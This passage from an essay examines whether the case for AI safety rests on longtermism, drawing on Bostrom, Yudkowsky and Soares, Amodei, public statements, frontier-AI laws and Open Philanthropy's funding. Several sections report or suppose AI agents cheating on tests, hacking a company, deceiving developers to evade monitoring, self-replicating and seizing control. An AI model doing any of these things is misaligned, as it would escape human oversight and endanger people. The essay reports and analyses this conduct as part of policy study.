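| Bostrom, 2014 | The human species and its cosmic endowment | Additional for the danger, essential for the priority | Solve the control problem first |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Whatever a badly designed system can damage | Absent | Do practical research on accidents |
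| Russell, 2019 | Human control, and possibly human life | Absent | Change how engineers give machines objectives |
| Ord, 2020 | Living people, their inheritance and their descendants | Additional for the concern, essential for the ranking | Make existential risk a global priority |

### What the cosmic hopes left behind

Critics can accept all this and still point out that people with cosmic hopes supplied the field's vocabulary and some of its institutions. The clearest example is the term "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, formerly the Journal of Transhumanism. In 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members wanted to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life.

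Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of its examples is a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. People can object to that outcome without hoping for a cosmic future. But another category, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops into something posthuman. The definition would count such a future as a catastrophe even if people in it were healthy, free and at peace for a million years.

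The definition of existential risk can also leave out disasters that most people would want to prevent. It concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines, so if an AI killed every human and then built a flourishing civilization, that might not count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who started from the interests of living people would be unlikely to draw the boundary in either place.

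The history of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, gives the critics a second example. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky described the goal of AI as understanding intelligence and creating "a human-equivalent or transhuman mind", and then asked whether such a mind would be benevolent. He treated safety as a requirement for a project he considered worthwhile. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had a different emphasis and gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The paper traced that idea from Good to the writers who called it the Singularity, including Vernor Vinge, whose *The coming technological singularity* quotes Good's definition.

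Even Good had hopes of remaking humanity. He wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". Critics who connect AI safety with older schemes for improving the human species can fairly cite that line, though Good's warning about machines doesn't depend on it.

The dates suggest that cosmic hopes did not produce the argument itself. Wiener described machines that pursue the wrong purpose too fast for us to intervene 42 years before Bostrom named existential risk, and Amodei and colleagues later restated much of the problem in terms of ordinary engineering. Cosmic hopes do help explain who worked on the problem in between. In 2002, someone who expected dangerous AI around 2100 and considered only people already alive had little reason to make AI safety a career, since nearly all of those people would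 be dead by 2100, while someone who considered the next billion years had a reason to start at once. As the expected date moved closer, people who had never cared about the next billion years also had a reason to work on it.

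## What advocates who are not longtermists say

Since 2023, tens of thousands of people have signed public calls for action on AI risk, including Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a former head of state. Few of them explain their ethics, so we can't tell from their statements who is a longtermist. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations may not mention them because the audience wouldn't care. But we can check whether the reason a person gives would still apply if only people alive today mattered.

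### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI. In his banquet speech, he began with harms already happening, such as mass surveillance and online fraud, and went on to new viruses and autonomous weapons. He ended with digital beings more intelligent than people, saying that we have no idea whether we can stay in control of them. He called this a longer-term threat, but only in comparison with dangers like fraud, and his concern does not depend on distant generations.

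Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell explained why they signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call, quotes both. Bengio expected AI to surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years". He wanted researchers to learn how to build systems that cannot harm people, either through their own goals or through misuse. He also wanted the public to have more say in decisions about "our collective future". That phrase could mean the next decade or the next million years, but his point about harm applies in both cases.

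Russell described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. He said that, according to its own developers, the technology has "a significant chance to cause human extinction". Governments similarly require drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. This argument does not require counting future lives or putting a price on present ones. It does depend on the developers being right that the chance is significant, and Russell did not say how small a chance would be acceptable.

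### People outside computing

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, told the Future of Life Institute that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", and asked for AI that serves dignity and justice. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, said that building smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control is "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, also an evangelical leader, feared that a careless race would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering.

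None of the three appealed to the far future, and Robinson did not mention deaths either. If superintelligence would take away people's dignity, that is a reason not to build it, however long humanity lasts. Governments' cost-benefit calculations also leave out such reasons, because the value of a statistical life puts a price on deaths but not on the loss of dignity.

Moore added that superintelligence is "completely unnecessary", because people can build narrower tools that cure diseases. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry made the same claim when they signed, but the press release contains no evidence for it. The case for delay depends heavily on whether the claim is true. If narrower tools can produce the same cures, people now alive lose little by waiting for superintelligence, but otherwise some of them will die during the wait.

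Elected politicians have cited more immediate dangers. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Alarmed by reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, they wrote that if researchers cannot stop models from going rogue, much of the country's digital infrastructure and the "essential systems that keep our society running" are at risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 can still agree with this argument.

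In his introduction to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an article by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people on Earth "within the next decade or two" by designing viruses. Most public statements give no date or death toll, but the case for AI safety based on people alive today needs both. If Smith is right about the timing, nearly all the victims would be alive now.

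### The book that predicts everyone's death

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Engineers do not design a modern AI system piece by piece. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, without understanding how it works inside.
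2. They therefore cannot choose what it will want. Evolution favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Training may likewise produce goals that nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive.
4. It would win any conflict with humanity, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

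Yudkowsky has also written about futures in which humanity's descendants fill the galaxies, but the four steps do not depend on those futures, because readers of the book would be among the dead. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints comments from July 2026 in which Soares similarly described self-replicating data centers that double every three hours until they cover the continents and crush humanity.

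Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that countries should jointly halt the development of superintelligence, a drastic measure they support because they are nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal. Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilization, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. But drivers can usually take another route when a bridge closes, whereas if AI would bring great medical advances, some people now alive would die waiting for it.

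How long a delay to superintelligence can be justified for the sake of people now alive depends heavily on the risk. On Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence could give people another 1,400 years of life, a 2% risk would not justify waiting even until 2035. A 20% risk could justify waiting until 2050, and a 90% risk until 2100, if the wait removed all the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend a very long halt without mentioning future generations because they put the risk so high. A reader who finds their argument plausible but puts the risk at 10% needs a further reason for such a halt.

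### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, who helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, now runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He began with a reason to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

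Amodei's reasons for slowing down are also near-term. One is that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he fears that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse would follow as AI becomes more powerful. He also listed bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks.

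All these reasons hold even if only people now alive count, and the delay Amodei had in mind could be justified on the same basis. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study how to make AI safe. At the actual death rate, and with a starting risk of 10%, people now alive gain from a two-year delay if it cuts the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. Amodei gave no figure for the reduction, but halving a 10% risk would cut it by 5 points, far more than needed to justify the delay.

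Amodei does not support a long halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the benefits are great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay uses the word "cosmic" only in a metaphor, when Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers can change the odds.

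These two essays do not settle what Amodei thinks about the far future. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published that January, he wrote of a civilization that might survive its adolescence and reach adulthood. The image takes in the whole species over a long time, though he describes adulthood as a world in which AI raises "the quality of life for everyone". He also criticized people who discuss AI risk in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Someone with that view would avoid talk of galaxies even if he cared about the far future.

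Amodei also has a commercial interest in how a slowdown works. He wants a coordinated one, so that companies can do safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals, but the leading company keeps its lead if everyone slows down together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a similar interest and gave a similar reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that companies may have to pace development to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities.

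### Three joint statements

Amodei and Altman signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It was the first of three prominent joint statements, each with a different demand.

| Statement | Demand | Stated reason | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Extinction | AI scientists, company heads, and experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons |
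| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Harms from lost freedoms to possible extinction | More than 71,000 people, including scientists, religious leaders, politicians and celebrities |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research | AI progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control it | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |

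The 2023 signers called extinction a danger but did not explain why it would be bad, so a parent worried about their children and a philosopher who counts 10^52 future lives could both sign. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued for foresight. Few people worried about pandemics before COVID-19, he said, and the world should put guardrails in place before AI surprises people too. He also wanted action on immediate harms such as misinformation.

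The signers wanted the risk from AI to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Ord estimates that AI is about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. On those estimates, someone who ranked dangers only by their threat to humanity's long-term potential would put AI far ahead. Listing the three together is closer to a ranking by the number of deaths they might cause. But a longtermist could accept the milder wording to win more signatures.

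In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* spelled out more of the harms, citing concerns about economic obsolescence, the loss of freedoms, dignity and control, national security, and "even potential human extinction". People who thought extinction impossible could therefore sign because they feared for their jobs or liberty. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers at the launch. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō gathered for the same petition. The signers include Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

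The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people who do not support the status quo may be undecided or want some other change.

The employees who signed in 2026 asked the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would require, in case one becomes necessary. They did not call for a slowdown or mention extinction. By one count that thezvi reproduced, they included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

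The statements support different parts of the case for AI safety. The 2023 statement calls for serious public action, the 2025 statement for delay, and the 2026 letter for the means to delay. None claims that the next charitable dollar should go to AI safety before it goes to fighting malaria.

### Reasons hidden by careful wording

A vague statement attracts more signers, so a signature is weaker evidence of why each person signed. Soares complained that the public would take the phrase "address emerging risks" in the 2026 letter to mean today's problems, such as AI agents breaking into other companies, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose, but defended it because it let people support the request without agreeing on the size of the danger.

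The signers disagreed, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Seventy of the first 1,134 explained themselves in public comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied from the letter's website in *Pacing the Frontier*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many plans for a pause would put control of AI in too few hands.

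None of the 70 mentioned settling space or how many people might live in the future. One, Klaudia Krawiecka of Meta, wrote that "we owe future generations a technology that was deployed with intention". An anonymous employee of Google wanted a world in which "my kids can have a full life". About 20 of the 70 complained of a race or competitive pressure, and only a handful wrote about survival. Most did not say how many people might be harmed.

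The clearest hope for a cosmic future came from a signer at OpenAI who posts as viemccoy. On social media, viemccoy wrote about "co-existing in a Multipolar galaxy" with many superintelligences, and gave this as a reason not to stop AI development. Viemccoy supported the letter because coordination could help prevent unlikely disasters, and promised to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent.

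### What the signatures can prove

One good argument that doesn't use longtermism is enough to show that someone can reach these conclusions without it. Hinton's fear of losing control and the legislators' fear for essential systems both provide a reason for public action, whether or not the people who sign such statements privately care about the next billion years.

It is much harder to show what most safety researchers believe. The 70 people who commented were 6% of the signers at the time, and the signers were about 4% of the staff at the three largest employers on the list. They chose to comment, and they knew journalists and colleagues would read what they wrote. Many of them also work on products or infrastructure, and safety researchers at universities and nonprofits could not sign.

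Longtermist writing may also have influenced people who give other reasons. *Statement on AI Extinction* says that the organizers of the 2023 statement hoped to bring "AI x-risk", short for Bostrom's term "existential risk", further into the range of views that people take seriously. But people can learn about a danger from someone whose values they do not share. For example, a parent who learns of an approaching asteroid from an astronomer who wants to colonize Mars may still fear it for their children's sake.

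Commercial interest explains some signatures better than others. Executives may welcome rules that slow their competitors or make their products sound powerful. But most of the people who signed in 2023 were academics with no AI company to protect, and Moore and Robinson do not sell AI models either.

A survey of safety researchers' motives would be better evidence than any of these statements. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely extinction is, but their answers do not show why they would mind it. The study by Schubert and colleagues comes closer. Most of its small sample of people who worked on or supported reducing existential risk judged extinction uniquely bad, but people with that view may still have chosen their work because they feared for their own lives.

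A more useful survey could ask researchers whether they would change careers to prevent each of two imaginary dangers. One would kill half of the people now alive, after which humanity would certainly recover. The other would harm nobody now alive but prevent all births after 2150. Researchers who would change careers only for the first are moved mainly by the danger to living people, and those who would do so only for the second are moved mainly by the future, though many might do so for either.

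## How governments justify rules for frontier AI

Legislators who threaten companies with fines have to define the harm they want to prevent. Since 2023, governments have written several such definitions for frontier AI. They cover engineered weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, and none of them mentions future generations.

### Bletchley and the British institute

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a statement on AI at Bletchley Park in England, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories feared deliberate misuse of the most capable models and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic,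 harm".

The governments did not define "catastrophic", so one that feared a few hundred deaths and one that feared extinction could both sign. They called the work urgent because AI was changing quickly and unpredictably while investment grew. They came closest to mentioning future generations when they listed the UN's Sustainable Development Goals among the things AI could help achieve.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit. The institute's original mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In the launch announcement, the government called humanity's complete loss of control over AI the most unlikely and extreme risk the institute would explore.

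In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it made national security and protecting citizens from crime the founding principles of its policy on AI development. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

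Loss of control remained a government concern. In a statement to Parliament on the day of his letter, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle wrote that the country had to consider the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. His reasons for acting were domestic. The official copy of the statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), opens with the government's plan for AI to bring prosperity. Kyle thought this would be impossible unless Britain could reduce the risks.

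The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Between 2023 and 2025, ministers shifted from speaking of humanity to British citizens, but they remained concerned about uncontrolled AI. Someone who cares only about people now living in Britain could support the institute under its current name or its earlier one, the AI Safety Institute.

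### Europe's systemic risk and China's framework

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computer operations.

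The definition contains no casualty figure. But companies must also report serious incidents, and a single death is enough to make an incident serious.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes. A company can test a model for these without estimating how many people would die, or never be born, if people lost control of it.

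European officials have mentioned extinction in speeches, but legislators did not put the word into their definition of systemic risk. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023.

Chinese officials have described loss of control more vividly. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. The framework is guidance and sets no casualty threshold or fines. Its description of loss of control resembles Bostrom's account of why an AI with almost any goal might gather resources, but it does not include his estimate of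 how many lives the galaxies could hold.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have put numbers on the harm. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

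- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopt the same numbers and the same list. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will not require companies to publish safety frameworks or hire independent auditors until 2028.

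All three states apply their laws to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and reserve most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed this computing threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

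Legislators in California and New York started with a higher casualty threshold. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original text required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment reduced this to more than 50. If the legislators had cared only about extinction, they would have had little reason to lower the threshold from 100 casualties to 50.

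The states also require companies to report "critical safety incidents", which can be much smaller. These include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, and some cases in which nobody is hurt. For example, a developer must report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

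### How far the thresholds are from extinction

The table compares these triggers with a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) and with the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive. In the damage row, each death counts as a $10 million loss.

| Trigger | Smallest harm that meets it | Size of a global catastrophe, relative to the trigger | Size of extinction, relative to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
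| Serious incident in the EU | 1 death | 5 billion times | 8 billion times |
| Loss-of-control incident in the three states | 1 injury | At least 5 billion times | At least 8 billion times |
| Catastrophic risk in the three states, by casualties | 51 deaths or serious injuries | 98 million times | 157 million times |
| Catastrophic risk in the three states, by damage | Just over $1 billion | 50 million times | 80 million times |
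| New York's original "critical harm" | 100 deaths or serious injuries | 50 million times | 80 million times |
| Bletchley Declaration, EU systemic risk, Chinese framework | No figure | – | – |

Because serious injuries count, an event could meet the states' definition without killing anyone. Harm on this scale is also familiar. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times the threshold.

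Aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft without considering future generations, and the state AI laws can be justified without considering them either. Even if we knew that humanity would die out in 2150 from a cause unrelated to AI, a nerve-gas attack on a stadium in 2030 would be just as worth preventing, and legislators would have the same reason to ask AI companies whether their models could help someone carry it out.

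The laws are also a poor fit for existential risk, and someone who began from Bostrom's definition would have drafted them differently. Although their threshold for harm is low, they miss some worse outcomes. The harm must come from a single incident, so AI systems that gradually took over decisions for thirty years, without any one disaster, might never meet the definition. The three states also exclude lawful federal government activity, so a future regime that used obedient AI to make its rule permanent could cause an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense while staying outside the statutes.

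### The federal government's unpublished reasons

The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which federal officials review frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order set no computing-power threshold for review and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The government did not publish the framework, and in a letter of 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president to release it. An official definition of the danger may exist, but outsiders have no published text against which to check the government's justification.

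On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Because nobody can enforce it in court, it doesn't need the precise definitions that a statute does, and it is weaker evidence of what harm the government is trying to prevent than the state laws are.

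### Why officials count present harms

How governments justify these rules depends partly on what the law allows officials to do. State legislatures have the power to protect the health and safety of their residents. The EU passed the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market, which helps explain why the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions the market before safety. Courts also need evidence they can check, and a prosecutor could show that 51 people were in hospital but could not prove that an incident had caused the loss of 10^52 future lives.

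Federal agencies must also follow cost-benefit rules that give almost no weight to effects on distant generations. State legislators do not have to follow them, but companies and budget committees still ask what a law would cost and whom it would protect.

National security gives officials an established reason to act, and departments that already have staff, laboratories and clearances. The British institute works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to SecurityInformed, which quotes Kyle describing the safety of citizens as the main job of any government. A minister who instead justified the work by its benefits to future inhabitants of other star systems would have trouble persuading the finance ministry, and probably the voters.

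Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's AI safety law, said the state was putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). She spoke of transparency, accountability and public safety, and praised AI's promise for curing disease. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and argued that Congress and the president should pass something similar (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

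These reasons also make it easier to win a majority. Legislators who disagree about abortion, population growth or the chance of extinction can all vote to prevent a chemical attack. A clause about people in the distant future would lose some of those votes and probably gain very few, because Americans ranked preventing extinction low in Coleman and colleagues' survey.

### Where governments do speak for the unborn

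Governments do sometimes consider future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It also created a commissioner who advises those bodies and can review their decisions but not overrule them. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to protect the climate for "present and future generations of humankind".

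Some government rules cover very long periods. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency set radiation limits for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, that apply for up to a million years. A federal court had rejected an earlier version that stopped at 10,000 years. The US government evidently considers it acceptable to regulate on behalf of people who do not exist yet.

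The difference probably lies in who would be harmed. Well-stored nuclear waste poses little danger to anyone alive today, so the case for storing it safely for a million years rests almost entirely on protecting future people. Climate change harms people now, but much of the damage from today's emissions will come later. An AI-assisted attack in 2030 would kill people who are already alive, and officials can justify preventing it without mentioning future generations. An AI law may therefore leave them out only because lawmakers already had sufficient reason to pass it.

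Governments sometimes invoke future generations when they are mainly protecting the young. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled part of a climate law unconstitutional because it left too many emission cuts until after 2030. Germany's constitution refers to future generations, but the people whose freedom the court found at risk were already alive, some of them teenagers.

Some documents connected to AI policy also express concern for future people. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations together with a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI governance. The EU's AI Act is meant to protect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose preamble mentions duties to future generations. A longtermist could fairly cite the declaration and the charter, although neither gives regulators a way to weigh trillions of possible lives against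 the cost of an audit.

### Drafters' motives

A law's text shows the reasons lawmakers were willing to defend in public, which may not be their actual motives. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the supporters of SB 53 included a large union, a state oversight commission and several groups worried that AI could go rogue. Some policy staff who work on such laws also owe their jobs to private funders with longtermist views.

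The low threshold is compatible with longtermist motives. Someone who fears extinction might want the state to hear about the first model that deceives its developer, or the first 51 casualties, because small failures could give warning of large ones. The phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer" is also unusual for a consumer-protection statute, and it sounds as though its drafters had read the literature on AI risk. But the bill needed votes from other legislators, and most of them could support it to protect the public from harm, as they do with fire codes.

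### Paperwork against extinction

These laws are modest compared with the danger some of their supporters describe. A large developer must write a safety framework, follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But the company largely decides which risks are acceptable, and no official has to approve a model before its release. The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

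Earlier bills in California and New York went further than the laws that were enacted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes its successor, which focuses instead on disclosure, reporting and transparency. The bill New York legislators first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law contains no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state also dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections, and lowered the fines.

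In New York, a company now risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Three million dollars is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. Fines also work poorly against the risk of extinction, because no one could enforce them afterward.

The reporting rules have gaps as well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, causing no known deaths or injuries. In California, an incident like that would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had also deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute whether each of those conditions was met.

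The duties also barely change with the size of the danger. A developer must take much the same steps whether it finds that its model might help someone kill 60 people or that the model might kill 6 billion. It must assess the risk, apply whatever measures its own framework prescribes, and publish a summary. California's legislators wrote that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the risk, but they put this in the findings and not in the operative rules.

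A legislature that believed AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction would presumably want the power to refuse permission, as aviation and nuclear regulators can. It could justify that power by the danger to living citizens, without counting future generations. Most of these legislators put the risk far below 10%, doubt that stricter rules would reduce it, or could not overcome opposition to such rules from the companies and the governor.

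## Whether cosmic stakes drive funding and priorities

Some critics argue that belief in cosmic stakes determined who got money, what they studied and what they neglected, even if people can defend AI safety without appealing to the far future. This claim about influence is separate from whether a policy is justified. A legislature can have good reasons to regulate AI even if the experts who advised it owed their jobs to funders who were thinking about the next billion years.

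In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that longtermism draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Her main example is climate change. She wrote that longtermists rank it below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone, although it is already killing people, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice.

If the critics are right that cosmic stakes drive funding, funders should cite the far future in their documents as a reason for their grants. Funding should have begun before the danger looked close, and some of it should have gone to work that does little for people alive today. We should also be able to name something that got less money as a result.

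### How Open Philanthropy divided its money

The best records come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had funded AI safety since 2015 and had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion by the time of the renaming.

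In January 2018 Open Philanthropy explained how it planned to choose between causes. It expected that scoring every grant on one scale would lead it to put nearly all its money behind a single set of values. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. On average a chicken then counts for 0.5% of a person, so helping 300,000 chickens beats helping 1,000 people. Campaigns that help chickens can do so very cheaply, so these campaigns would win almost every comparison.

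On a single scale, 10^52 future lives would outweigh every chicken and every child with malaria. Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid this, so it planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own values and its own standard for grants. Each bucket can spend only its own share, which limits how much cosmic numbers can affect funding. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares the arrangement to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree in advance to split the winnings.

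Open Philanthropy still planned to give the largest share, at least 50% of all available capital, to the long-termist buckets. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommendations. It would judge long-termist grants by how much they improved the odds of "favorable long-term outcomes for civilization". This is the critics' strongest documentary evidence, because the field's largest funder publicly said it would judge at least half its giving by its effect on the far future.

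### Would anyone else have paid in 2017?

Open Philanthropy's early grants included $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to Georgetown University in 2019 to start a center on security and technology. At the time, governments were spending almost nothing on AI safety, and many AI researchers thought the danger was decades away or imaginary.

Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, conceded part of the critics' point in *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world* (2023), writing in a personal capacity that people no longer need longtermism to put existential risk first. But she thought longtermism was more likely to have determined whether people prioritized such risks in the past, when the risks seemed less likely to arise soon, or at all.

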